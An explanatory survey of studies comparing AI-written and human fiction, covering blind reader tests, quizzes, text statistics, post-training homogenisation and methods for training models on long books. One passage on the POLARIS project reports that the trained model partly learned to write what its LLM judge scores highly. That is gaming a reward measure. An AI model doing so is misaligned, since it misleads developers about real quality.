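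All these features probably helped the machine, except length, whose effect could go either way. The age of the models worked against it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all date from 2024, and by late 2026 each had several successors. The prompting results are the most likely to be out of date, since one of the three models was already close to parity on quality. As of December 2026, no study seems to have repeated the prompting condition with current models and trained judges. Mirowski and colleagues say that newer models appear to write better, but their example is the fine-tuning experiment itself, in which the improvement came from retraining an existing model.

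### How the writers reacted

A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the 28 writers gave hour-long interviews, which Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed. Each writer had received fifteen pairs of passages to look over. In ten, a judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and in five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's.

Many of the writers were shaken. One, who had expected to be able to spot AI writing, was "pretty horrified". Another went back to their own work to look for something a machine could not mimic. A third had felt confident about imitating Roxane Gay, but began to doubt their grasp of language. The passage from the model fine-tuned on Gay's work had been judged better than the human ones on style in 71 of 72 judgments. Some writers responded by placing the value of writing in the process, as a way of seeing or thinking, rather than in the finished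 text.

The writers reacted this way after the researchers showed them only cases in which the AI had won. A random sample would have included many human wins, especially over prompted models, and would presumably have caused less distress. The interviews are more useful as evidence of how the judges worked. One writer admitted to looking "primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. If others did the same, even trained readers may have been rewarding smoothness when they judged dozens of short passages for a fee.

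Another writer compared AI's homogenising voice to the effect of American MFA programmes. Several participants agreed that the programmes push students towards a particular way of writing, partly because so many arrive having read the same books. If they are right, the human competitors shared habits that made their work less distinctive than their credentials suggest. Novelists who learned to write outside these programmes might have been harder or easier to beat, but the experiment cannot show which.

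### Vauhini Vara's test

Vauhini Vara, who had reported on the research for *The New Yorker*, persuaded Tuhin Chakrabarty to let her compete with a model trained on her books. She then asked people who knew her writing to distinguish her passages from the model's imitations. The novelist Karan Mahajan, who teaches at Brown University and has read her work for about twenty years, could not tell them apart, according to Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, a conversation with both writers.

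The test deals with one weakness of the larger experiment. Some of the passages came from a novel Vara had not yet published, so the model could not have seen any of the book in training. The model worked from her earlier books and a description of the new scene. Vara, who prides herself on doing something different in each project, said the result "hurt my sense of my own originality".

But it was a small, informal test, and Vara chose passages that she expected to be tricky, including a couple that she thought might pass for AI. This made the readers' task harder than a random selection would have, and mistaking her writing for a machine's is a different error from the reverse. The test also measured only whether readers could tell the texts apart, not which they thought better. Mahajan pointed out that readers may not prefer the text they recognize as human. He thought he might choose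 an AI-generated book with less voice but a far more compelling story over a book by Vara with a wonderful voice and a weak plot.

Literary Hub also says that creative-writing students in Chakrabarty's research preferred AI imitations to "the writers themselves", or could not tell the difference. The published experiment did not compare AI imitations with the imitated writers' own work.

### Human and AI endings in Japanese fiction

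Both the fine-tuning experiment and Vara's test set a person against a machine. Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, added a third option, a person working with a machine. They took the openings of 25 Japanese stories by professional and amateur writers, each opening 300 to 500 syllables long, and gave every story four endings:

- the author's own ending
- an ending that ChatGPT-4 wrote after seeing only the opening
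- an ending that ChatGPT-4 wrote with detailed instructions to work as an experienced fiction writer
- an ending that ChatGPT-4 drafted over several prompts and the story's author then edited

The stories included literary fiction, popular fiction and light novels, a Japanese form of young adult fiction. Fifty-eight people with backgrounds in creative writing read all four endings in random order, without knowing how each was produced, and ranked them. Some then discussed their criteria in focus groups.

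The edited AI endings had the highest average rank for quality, followed by the authors' own endings, the AI endings written with detailed instructions, and the AI endings written with no instructions. The differences were small compared with how much rankings varied within each kind of ending. Asano and Bastos single out only one difference as statistically significant, the one between the edited endings and those ChatGPT-4 wrote with no instructions. The study therefore does not establish that collaboration beats a human writer working alone, or that a human writer beats a well-instructed model.

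Readers put the edited endings last for originality. Asano and Bastos think editing with AI produces polished, coherent prose that readers find accessible, but weakens the individual style that literary fiction depends on. The fine-tuning experiment could not have shown this trade-off, because its readers answered questions about quality and style but not originality, and the scenes were not the writers' own.

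The edited endings had two rounds of work, and their editor knew the story best, so part of their advantage in quality may have come from the extra attention rather than the AI. ChatGPT-4 was also an old model by 2026, and it was continuing a human opening that supplied the characters, the situation and the tone.

Asano and Bastos conclude that AI reduces the variation in quality more than it raises quality. On this view, an author who edits a model's draft will write fewer bad endings but not more outstanding ones, and writers who fail less often have an advantage when scores are averaged over 25 stories.

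## Blind comparisons judged by general readers

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trained readers favoured AI writing only after they had fine-tuned a model, but general readers tended to prefer the AI passages even when the model was only prompted. In most other tests, general readers either tend to prefer the AI texts or rate AI and human texts about equally. The preference is usually small, so the results can depend a good deal on which texts the researchers chose, how many they used and what they told the readers.

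### Short stories

In one of the larger tests, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave each of 1,682 adults one of six short stories (*Bot or not*, *Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). Human authors wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on comparable themes. The researchers told some readers that a person had written their story and others that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. Readers then rated the story's quality and how absorbing they found it.

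Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026). Believing that a person had written the story raised ratings by about a further 3%, so AI stories falsely labeled as human received the highest ratings. The experiment was not strictly blind, because every reader saw a label. But AI and human stories each carried both labels, so the average across labels still shows how readers responded to the texts themselves.

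About 280 people read each story, which makes the ratings of those six stories quite precise. Conclusions about AI stories in general are much less certain, because the experiment compares only three stories with three others. If ChatGPT's stories and human stories were equally good on the whole, and a researcher drew three of each at random, the AI stories would have the higher average half the time. All three would beat all three human stories in one draw out of twenty. Reducing this uncertainty would require more stories, however many people read each one.

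Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, by contrast used many stories with few readers for each. They gave 100 students at a German university 50 minutes to write a story of up to 400 words that was as entertaining as possible. Each student had a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, received the same 100 requests. Each of 380 readers recruited online read one of the 200 stories, and the researchers did not mention AI until the end of the questionnaire.

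On seven-point scales, readers enjoyed the students' and ChatGPT's stories about equally (4.89 and 4.94) and found them about equally novel. They were also about equally doubtful that a professional had written them (3.34 and 3.28). The only difference was that the students' stories drew readers further into their world (4.90 against 4.65). That gap is barely statistically significant, and the researchers compared the stories on four main measures, so it could easily be due to chance.

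If the gap is real, Appel and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The students used "I", "me" and "my" about thirteen times as often as ChatGPT did, and stories with more personal pronouns tended to absorb readers more. In the researchers' statistical model, pronouns account for roughly 70% of the gap. This weakness would be easy to fix, since anyone can ask a chatbot to write in the first person.

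Other early research found that AI stories were competent but not very involving. Haoran Chu, who ran experiments with ChatGPT stories, told the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) that AI was good at consistency and logic but "still weaker at writing engaging stories than people are". But Sears and Weisberg's readers found ChatGPT's stories more absorbing than the human ones. Newer models may have overcome the weakness, or the human stories in the later experiment may have been duller. Genre may also matter. Appel and colleagues contrast their result with work by Raffloer and Green, who found that readers enjoyed AI's romance and science fiction stories more than graduate students' stories.

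Two smaller tests compared AI with much stronger writers than students working for course credit. Chakrabarty and colleagues had left the famous authors' own prose out of their experiment, but Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, included a story by Alberto Moravia, one of the best-known Italian writers of the twentieth century. The other two stories were by ChatGPT-4o, which Farrell had prompted to copy the plot and style of Moravia's. Twenty volunteers at a public library in the small town of Mortara read all three in full, without titles or authors' names, and rated each from 0 to 10. Farrell excluded two volunteers who did not rate every story.

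| Story | Length (words) | Average mark | First places, including ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravia, *L'incosciente* | 1,807 | 6.83 | 6 |
| ChatGPT-4o, first story | 1,626 | 7.33 | 9 |
| ChatGPT-4o, second story | 1,331 | 7.42 | 7 |

The two AI stories took 16 of the 22 first places, but readers who ranked the stories at random would have given them about 15. The differences in average marks are also no larger than one would expect by chance from 18 readers. So the test does not show that the library's readers preferred ChatGPT to Moravia, but, strikingly, Moravia had no visible advantage. One reader thought that Moravia's story might be by an English novelist, apparently Nick Hornby, while readers linked the AI stories to Cesare Pavese and Italo Calvino, two of Moravia's Italian contemporaries.

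Farrell had used the same texts in earlier experiments with trainee and professional translators, where grammatical errors and English-sounding Italian in the AI stories came up. None of the library readers mentioned either problem, perhaps because Farrell had asked the translators to look for AI writing but asked the library readers only how much they liked each story.

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) ran a larger but looser test on his blog, using stories by several fantasy authors and by ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite* reports that 964 people voted on eight stories of about 350 words each, one of them by Robin Hobb. An AI story got the highest rating, and the AI stories also scored higher on average. Only one of the contributing authors had sent Lawrence guesses about which stories were AI's by the time the results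 went up. That author got four of five guesses wrong and named two AI stories as favourites. Lawrence warned that the test was not scientifically rigorous. Like Sears and Weisberg's, it used only a handful of stories, and people who vote on a novelist's blog are presumably keener on fantasy than most readers.

### Guessing the author

Sears and Weisberg also ran two experiments on whether readers could tell a person's story from ChatGPT's. Each of 905 people read one of each, on the same theme, and tried to pick the one by a person. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, about 40% succeeded in one experiment and 52% in the other. News coverage tended to repeat the lower, more dramatic figure, and The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) gave only the 40%.

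Sears and Weisberg describe their readers as no better than chance, which is true of both experiments, but 40% is clearly worse than chance. If the 905 people divided about equally between the two experiments, guessing would nearly always have produced a score between 45% and 55%. Readers who score 40% must be noticing some difference between the stories and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

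The readers who did best said they had experience with AI systems, but expertise in fiction did not help. Similarly, Appel and colleagues found in Germany that heavy chatbot users tended to suspect AI more when it had written the story, while people who rarely used chatbots did not. The ability to recognise AI prose seems to come from reading a lot of it.

People had made the same kind of mistake with poetry in 2024, when Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked them to tell poems by well-known poets from ChatGPT's. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance, and rated the AI poems more favourably. Porter and Machery's explanation, which the journalist Max Read quotes in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, is that people who seldom read poetry like simple poems better because they are easier to understand, and mistake the complexity of human poems for a machine's incoherence.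 Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare* describes one participant who, after reading T. S. Eliot, complained in capital letters that the poem made no sense and could not have come from someone with feelings.

Earlier experiments with poems had mixed results, and some favoured human poets. How researchers select the AI poems can affect the result. Köbis and Mossink found that readers could tell AI poems from human ones when a computer drew the AI poems at random, but not when a person picked the best. Selection matters for stories too, because a researcher who asks a model for ten and uses the best one is testing the model and an editor together. Dorothea Lasky, the only living poet in Porter and Machery's experiments, told the Washington Post that readers who enjoyed an AI poem had had a good experience with a poem, and that she did not care who wrote it.

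### The New York Times quiz

The most widely quoted figure about general readers comes from a New York Times quiz of March 2026, in which 54% of more than 86,000 people preferred the AI text. The quiz, made by the journalists Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson, showed five pairs of short passages, each with one passage by a human writer and one by an AI, and asked which read better. The AI had also chosen the human passages.

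Critics objected to almost every part of this design. Read calls the quiz "a deeply defective experiment" and says people were wildly over-interpreting its results, but does not doubt that most people would struggle to recognise well-prompted AI writing. One obvious problem is that an AI chose the human passages. It may have favoured passages whose strengths a model can reproduce, which would have made the human side easier to match. It may also have chosen famous passages that were unusually hard to beat, so it is unclear which side the choice favoured.

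A reader who commented on Read's essay objected that the quiz took each passage out of its book, which makes human prose impossible to place. A paragraph from a novel often depends on what came before it, unlike a paragraph that a model wrote for a quiz.

With 86,000 people, the margin of error is about a third of a percentage point, so chance can hardly explain a result four points above parity. Having only five pairs is a much greater limitation. An overall 54% could mean that each AI passage won narrowly, or equally that one won 74% of the choices and the other four lost with 49% each. In the second case, the result would largely reflect one unlucky choice of human passage.

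The 54% figure does not show how many readers had a preference. The AI would win 54% of the choices if 92 of every 100 readers had no preference and chose at random, while the other eight always chose the AI passage. It could also win 54% if readers had strong but opposite preferences that nearly cancelled out.

The quiz does give fairly robust evidence that large numbers of newspaper readers do not favour human writing when they judge a single paragraph at a time, even though many of them probably wanted to. For those passages, AI has narrowly met the second threshold, a general preference for the AI text. A publisher who used a 54% result to choose between two cover blurbs would satisfy only four more readers in every hundred than by tossing a coin.

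### News and other non-fiction

Evidence on non-fiction is thinner and does not clearly favour AI. The result least favourable to machines comes from a survey led by Sina Thäsler-Kordonouri of the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, in which more than 3,000 online news readers in Britain each rated one of 24 articles. Journalists had written half of the articles by hand and used automation for the other half. MediaPost's *Copy Written By Journalists Is Easier To Understand Than AI-Driven Content* reports that readers found the automated articles significantly harder to understand and complained about odd or difficult words and the handling of numbers. The result may not apply to current language models, because the survey predates them and automation is a broader category.

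In 2026, another 1,054 people judged news texts by human writers and by six language models. They could not reliably tell the human texts from the AI ones, even when the model was small enough to run on a good home computer. People who reported expertise in the subject did better, with a correlation of 0.35 between expertise and accuracy. Accuracy also seemed to fall after about thirty texts in a row, but this finding needs checking. Participants made 2,318 judgments in total, or about two each, so very few can have read thirty texts. These results concern whether readers can identify AI news, not whether they prefer it.

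In *A moral Turing test* (2026), from Google DeepMind, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by people and some by language models. They identified the source more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time, and on the whole agreed about equally with the human and AI justifications. So readers can sometimes recognise AI in an argument when they cannot in a story, possibly because they see chatbots explain and justify things every day but seldom see them write fiction.

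### Why general readers lean towards AI

The leading explanation is that AI prose is clearer and easier to read, which is also how Porter and Machery explained the results for poetry. Post-training would contribute to this, because it rewards the replies that people prefer. Read points out that a quiz asking which of two passages reads better is therefore very close to the task the model was trained on. Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University quoted in Il Foglio, says that models learn to be "a sort of average, inoffensive and accommodating individual" who can appeal to almost everyone.

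Readers' comments fit this explanation. Farrell's volunteers often praised the AI stories as clear and fluid, while some found Moravia's slow, confusing or long-winded. They also called the AI stories clichéd, predictable and moralistic, but did not take off many marks for these faults.

If readers prefer writing that is easy to read, AI should do best against difficult human writing and worst against writing that is already clear. The results broadly fit this pattern. ChatGPT's poems beat those of poets such as Eliot, its stories tied with those of students, who presumably write plainly, and automated news lost to articles by journalists, whose job is to write clearly. These comparisons involved different models, languages and years, so the pattern is only suggestive.

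The commenter on Read's essay recalled that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge undergraduates poems without the poets' names, and that the students tended to prefer mediocre poems and dismiss difficult ones as incoherent. Evidently, readers can favor easier texts even when no AI is involved.

The fine-tuning experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Fine-tuning removed much of the assistant's polish. If general readers had liked the prompted passages mainly for that polish, their preference for AI writing should have weakened, but it grew. The fine-tuned passages may still have been easier to read than the human ones, particularly after GPT-4o corrected them, but general readers were evidently responding to more than smoothness.

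Read suggests instead that people who know one of two passages is by AI guess which one is human, often wrongly, and then prefer it because they want to prefer human work. Sears and Weisberg's first experiment is a fairly direct check on this, because its readers were told who the author was and had no need to guess. If liking followed belief about the author, AI and human stories with the same label would have scored about the same. Instead the AI stories scored 6% higher on quality, about twice the effect of the label. Readers who distrusted the labels would weaken this check, but there were probably too few of them to produce the whole gap.

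The German readers' ratings are a second reason for doubt. They rated their stories before anyone mentioned AI, and those who later suspected a machine had enjoyed their story only slightly less. The correlation was −0.13, so suspicion accounts for less than 2% of the variation in enjoyment. AI prose compares well with human prose even among readers who have no reason to think about AI, though guessing probably does affect the results of a quiz that people know to be about AI.

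Read's argument may matter more for the next ten years than for the results so far. Read notes that people on social networks already treat em dashes, and sentences that reject one thing to assert another, as signs of AI, although both were common in competent prose a few years ago. If this spreads, general readers may come to prefer rougher, odder writing because they associate it with people, and a model that wrote in the style of 2026 would start losing tests that it now wins. Developers could then train models to write more roughly. Read sees no technical barrier to that, but mentions the objection that paying customers mostly want smooth paragraphs for cover letters and book reports.

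The main alternative to the ease-of-reading explanation is that AI wins short comparisons because they leave out what it does badly. FlowingData, a data visualisation website, remarked of the Times quiz that isolated passages do not require sustained coherence, and guessed that longer ones would favour human writers for now. Some independent support comes from StoryScope, a tool that compares the narrative features of human and AI fiction. Its developers told 404 Media, for *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, that it can identify concrete differences such as the number of subplots. A 350-word story has hardly any room for a subplot, so readers in Lawrence's test would not have noticed the lack of one.

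In the tests so far, there is no sign that AI does worse as texts get longer, though it should if short texts favored it. AI won narrowly with single paragraphs, tied or won with stories of 300 to 400 words, and at least tied with Moravia at up to 1,800. But the human opponents changed along with the length, and even 1,800 words is a small fraction of a novel.

Ease of reading may help AI win these comparisons, and the shortness of the texts may keep it from losing them. If ease is the main cause, an AI novel should keep much of its appeal for general readers, who may value a quick read even more over three hundred pages than over one. If shortness is the main cause, the novel's appeal should fade as the chapters go by. To separate the two, researchers could give the same readers a human story and an AI story of perhaps ten thousand words each, and ask them after the first page and again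 at the end which they prefer.

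## Measurements of the texts, from single sentences to whole books

Few volunteers will read ten thousand words for an experiment, and none will read a thousand stories. Software can analyze that much text and find differences between AI and human writing that no single reader would notice. These measurements don't show whether a difference matters to anyone, so linking them to quality requires a separate argument.

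### How predictable the next word is

Uncertainty is how hard it is for a language model to predict each word from the words before it. Suppose a story reads "She opened the letter and", and the model gives "read" a probability of 1/2 as the next word, "wept" 1/8 and "ate" 1/1,000. If the author wrote "read", the word was as hard to predict as a coin toss. "Wept" would have been as hard to predict as one of eight equally likely words, and "ate" as one of a thousand.

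Perplexity averages these numbers over a passage. A word with probability 1/2 followed by one with probability 1/8 has a perplexity of √(2 × 8) = 4. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

The part in brackets, before the exponential, is the average surprise. By this measure, the human sentences in Sui's comparison of story continuations were two to four times as surprising as those written by 28 versions of open models.

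Most of that gap arises because each model scored its own sentences, and a model assigns high probability to its own choices. When Sui had a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, score the sentences of four of the models, the human sentences were only 1.02 to 1.16 times as surprising as the models'. The median sentence from *The New Yorker* had a perplexity of 22.5, against 15.4 to 21.3 for the models' sentences. The paper's conclusion still gives the figure of two to four.

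A second measure, which held up better, compares how probable a word is given the whole story so far with how probable it is given only the current sentence. When Llama calculated the probabilities, including the earlier story made the words of a typical *New Yorker* sentence about 3.7 times as probable, and the words of the models' sentences 5.6 to 6.9 times as probable. So the models rely more on the preceding text, while the human authors more often introduce something it did not suggest.

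Post-training widened the gap in surprise for most of the model families, though not for Llama or Mistral. The effect was smaller in larger models. In the OLMo 2 family, post-training widened the gap by 38% in the smallest model and 8% in the largest. Results on the second measure were more mixed. Of the eleven models that Sui tested on *New Yorker* stories both before and after post-training, the gap widened in seven, narrowed in three and stayed the same in one.

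A sentence can also be hard to predict because it is nonsense, so Sui checked whether uncertainty went with quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for the models', so uncertainty accounts for about 1% of the variation in quality. In roughly a third of the tests, quality peaked at a high but not extreme level of uncertainty. The quality scores came from a program trained on experts' preferences, and no person read the sentences. Sui calls the relationship strong in the conclusion, but it is better described as consistent and weak.

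Uncertainty would also be a poor target for developers, because raising a model's temperature setting keeps increasing it even after the text turns to gibberish. Sui tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the gap may be different in the leading commercial models of late 2026.

### What post-training narrows

Texts can also be alike in ways other than having predictable words. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 32B, a model whose developers released a copy from each stage of its training. The first copy was the base model, the second had learned to imitate example dialogues, the third had also learned to produce replies that raters prefer, and the last had also been rewarded for answers a program can check. The researchers gave every copy the openings of 3,023 *New Yorker* stories and 330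 stories by writers chosen less selectively, then compared each continuation with the author's own.

They measured how unevenly a story moves between topics, since human writers tend to stay on one subject for several sentences and then jump. They also measured the emotion in each sentence, as labelled by a classifier, and how much style varied from one story to the next. These were the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

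| Measure | Human authors | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Unevenness of topic (human = 100) | 100 | 92 | 78 |
| Variety of style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The base model was more melodramatic than people and about six times as varied in style. After post-training, it was less melodramatic and less varied than people. Post-training changed sadness and warmth much less than conflict and surprise. So language models in general are not limited to the narrow range of a finished assistant.

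Post-training also removed most of the differences between kinds of fiction. In the human stories, conflict, surprise and curiosity took up about 41% of sentences in *The New Yorker*, 26% in stories from guided workshops and 23% in stories from a free self-publishing site. In the final model's continuations, the shares for the three collections were within about three percentage points of one another. The model came closer to the self-published stories than to *The New Yorker* only because those stories were already near its default.

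One could reply that a good editor also cuts melodrama and evens out the style. Li and colleagues answer that *The New Yorker* edits its stories heavily, and the final model was furthest from those stories. That is a fair answer about literary fiction, but it doesn't show that readers would mind, since the researchers tested no readers and make no claim about quality. Many people enjoy detective series partly because each book resembles the last, and the general readers who liked AI prose for being clear and fluid may have liked some of this flatness too.

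Models also build settings differently. In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) gave four models the first sentences of 1,000 English and 1,000 German books, mostly from before 1920 or 1940, and had them write four chapters from each. A classifier sorted every sentence by how it presented space. In "action space", characters move around and use things, and in "perceived space", the surroundings mainly create a mood.

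In English, mood accounted for about 19% of the human authors' first 15 sentences and 47% of GPT-4.1's. Frank Norris's novel *McTeague* (1899) opens with its hero having dinner, buying a pitcher of beer and going back to his office to doze. In GPT-4.1's version, which began with the same first sentence, he sits at the table under a "sullen" sky, turning a fork over in his hands.

The pattern is weaker in German, where only GPT-4.1 used clearly more mood than the human authors over the whole text. The human books are also old, and nobody told the models when the books were written, although Rohrbacher and colleagues found no steady trend over the period their collection covers. They suggest that the people who rate replies during post-training may reward atmospheric prose, but they did not test how readers respond to it.

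### One good story and a thousand similar ones

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, generated 20,000 stories with four current models and five prompts, and found that 88.3% of them contained words from a list of only eleven. The list included the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the professions clockmaker and librarian, and lighthouses. Each story might pass a blind comparison on its own, even though the set as a whole is repetitive.

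The four models hardly differed in this, so switching between them would not help much. The words are rare in published literature and in pre-training data. Hamilton and Mimno found them in preference data, the collections of preferred replies that developers use in post-training, and they think all current models were probably trained on this material. Stories like the lighthouse ones are uncommon even there. Much of the fiction in post-training data involves copyrighted characters or adult content, so a small set of examples seems to have had an outsized effect.

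AI stories resemble one another in more than names. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and automated judges compared a reference story with two others and chose the one with the more similar narrative. Across ten models, they overwhelmingly judged AI stories closer to other AI stories than to human ones, and stories by the same model were especially alike. *Style over Story* (2025) cites earlier research in which unusual plot elements recurred both within one model's stories and across different models.

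This comparison may look unfair because it sets one model against many people, and a single novelist who answered the same request a thousand times would also repeat themselves. Li and colleagues partly checked for this by having each version of OLMo continue the same opening five times. The finished model's attempts varied in style only about 40% as much as the base model's, so post-training makes a model repeat itself more. Still, one model does take the place of many writers when millions of people ask it for stories, and this could make fiction as a whole more uniform.

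None of this makes any particular story worse. The problem also looks partly fixable, since developers could change the preference data. But a developer who only penalised the eleven words would score very well on that measure and might still get a thousand stories that share some other character, such as a bell repairer named Tobias.

### Teaching a model to write a book

Ordinary chatbots don't write anything close to the length of a novel. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that replies in a large collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 385 words. The average piece of Harry Potter fan fiction has around 20,000 words, and the average Harry Potter novel has 197,000, more than 500 times as many as the average reply.

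Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, from the company Pageshift Entertainment, describe a way to train a model on whole books. They began with about 6,000 out-of-copyright books and worked backwards from each finished text:

1. A model divided every chapter into scenes and summarised each scene in short bullet points. It also marked the scene from 0 to 100 on seven qualities, including action, dialogue and pacing.
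2. It combined the scene summaries into chapter summaries, with notes on the characters and the prose style.
3. It condensed the chapters into a plan of the whole book, which covered the story arcs, the main characters, the rules of the fictional world and the type of story.
4. It wrote a request that a user might plausibly have made for such a book. The requests varied in length and tone, and some contained deliberate spelling mistakes.

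For training, the researchers reversed the order. Given the request, the new model had to produce the plan, then the first chapter, then a plan and text for each later chapter. The chapters it had to reproduce were the human author's own words. Plans made up about 39% of the training text and the books themselves about 60%.

The first chapter comes early so that a user can abandon a bad book before paying to generate the rest. The researchers also started from a base model, Ministral 3 14B, because assistant models are trained to be honest and explain things, while novels need liars, unreliable narrators and unanswered questions.

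They report that their model beats GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality. No person judged the writing. Because the researchers consider language models unreliable judges of fiction, they used a model only to pick out facts from each text, such as a character's goal or an unanswered question, and then applied fixed rules to decide whether the text passed each of seven tests. Each model answered 360 requests for books, and the table below shows the share of texts that passed. Its last column gives the best result among three other models they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

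| Test | Pageshift's model | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The setup turns into a live problem | 34% | 19% | 23% | 44% |
| A character's goal stays active | 31% | 19% | 38% | 44% |
| A blocked goal provokes a response | 74% | 25% | 51% | 64% |
| A mystery remains open | 32% | 7% | 6% | 16% |
| The initial situation is clear | 80% | 79% | 87% | 94% |
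| The viewpoint stays under control | 89% | 87% | 92% | 93% |
| Background appears when the story needs it | 16% | 4% | 4% | 14% |

Pageshift's model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and Claude on four. It beat all five rivals on three. Its clearest lead was in leaving a mystery open, which fits the idea that assistants explain too much.

The claim about books rests on first chapters, and mostly on their first twelve paragraphs, which is as far as the rules normally apply. The scores include no published novels, so we can't tell whether passing the last test 16% of the time is very poor or typical of a good novelist. The rules come from theories of narrative, and a good opening can break several of them.

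The results for later chapters are considerably worse. Zierstek and colleagues scored how closely each chapter followed its own plan, and the average fell from 73% for the first chapter to 51% for the last. Part of the user's request had already been lost during planning. In original fiction, the short preview of the book kept 94% of what the user had asked for, but the full plan kept only 54% of what was in the preview. In very long texts, the model eventually starts repeating itself and cannot recover. The researchers conclude that the method is not yet reliable for whole books. They tested later chapters only on a small model, not the larger ones.

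### Rewarding longer stories

A second approach is to score a model's stories and reward the good ones. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) started with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model whose stories get worse as they get longer. For each prompt, the model wrote five stories, and an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored them on 16 main qualities and faults. Training then made the model more likely to write like the better stories of the five and less likely to write like the worse ones.

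The five stories can be about equally good, which leaves little to learn from, so the researchers added a sixth by a human author to each group. The human stories came from 100 anthologies, and none was longer than 4,000 words. Each training run cost just under $500.

The researchers then asked for stories of up to 12,000 words, with 30 prompts in the longest group, and used a different judge, GPT-5.4, to score them. The highest possible score is 108, and a story with enough faults can score below zero.

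| Writer | 1,000–4,000 words | 4,000–8,000 words | 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 68.1 | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.4 | 59.5 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| POLARIS-9B | about 57 | 48.2 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before this training | 35.1 | 8.7 | −11.8 |

The training clearly helped the small model, which kept most of its score at lengths it had not been trained on. But it tended to stop early, writing about 72% of the words requested in the longest group.

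The top rows are more relevant to the comparison with human writers. GPT-5.4 outscored the human authors on short stories but fell well behind them on the longest ones. GPT-5.4 was also the judge and may have scored its own stories too generously, but that would apply at every length, so it can hardly explain the drop. This is some of the best evidence that AI fiction gets worse, relative to human fiction, as it gets longer. However, the result depends on the checklist. On a second one, EQ-Bench Longform, GPT-5.4 scored 77.0 in the longest group and the human authors scored 77.1.

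The project also shows that a measure of writing quality can become less reliable when models are trained on it. Models trained on the positive qualities alone began to write purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for overwrought language. They also had to correct for inflated marks on short stories, which had fewer sentences in which to make mistakes.

Two people then compared POLARIS-9B's texts blind with those of other models. They preferred POLARIS-9B to the original Qwen model 67.5% of the time, but to Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size, only 51% of the time. Rankings by Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that had supplied the training rewards, implied a win rate of about 68% against the larger model. The prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that POLARIS-9B partly learned to write texts that its judge scores highly. The readers praised POLARIS-9B's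 voice but complained about heavy, jargon-filled language and contradictory details.

### Keeping a long story consistent

Contradictions are one fault that software can look for in long texts without having to judge taste. *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on simulated story worlds. At each step, a player chose an action, the model narrated the result, and everything it narrated became a fixed fact. The 6,048 attempts began from 42 starting situations with five characters each, and each story was meant to last 20 steps.

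LLM judges looked for contradictions and also scored how richly each story developed, since a story in which nothing happens is easy to keep consistent. Checked against human annotations, the judges were right about contradictions 86% of the time.

Among the six leading models, 56% of the contradictions that appeared by step 20 came after step 10, so a test half as long would have missed them. Conflicts over time, such as an event on the wrong day, were the most common kind. But the most consistent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, seldom contradicted itself and scored an average of 99 out of 100 for consistency across the different set-ups. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the richest stories but was less consistent.

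Adding more software around the model did not solve this. Giving each character its own copy of the model to propose actions made the leading models' stories about 15 points richer but about 3 points less consistent. A separate memory that recorded the state of the world after each step did not reliably improve consistency, and made stories more likely to break off early. The models could already see the full story, so the memory may have added little except another thing that could fail. Staying consistent is also much easier over twenty steps of a game than over a novel with a dozen characters and a secret that must be kept until the last chapter.

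### Who has read the AI books

Researchers have generated whole books with AI, but they have rarely asked anyone to read one from beginning to end. For *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), models wrote books averaging 49,000 words, about the length of a short novel. Annotators judged each book from five random passages, then answered questions about the whole book, including how surprising the ending was. Their agreement was only 0.17 on a scale similar to kappa. The researchers attribute this to the subjectivity of the task and the length of the books, which made the story hard to follow.

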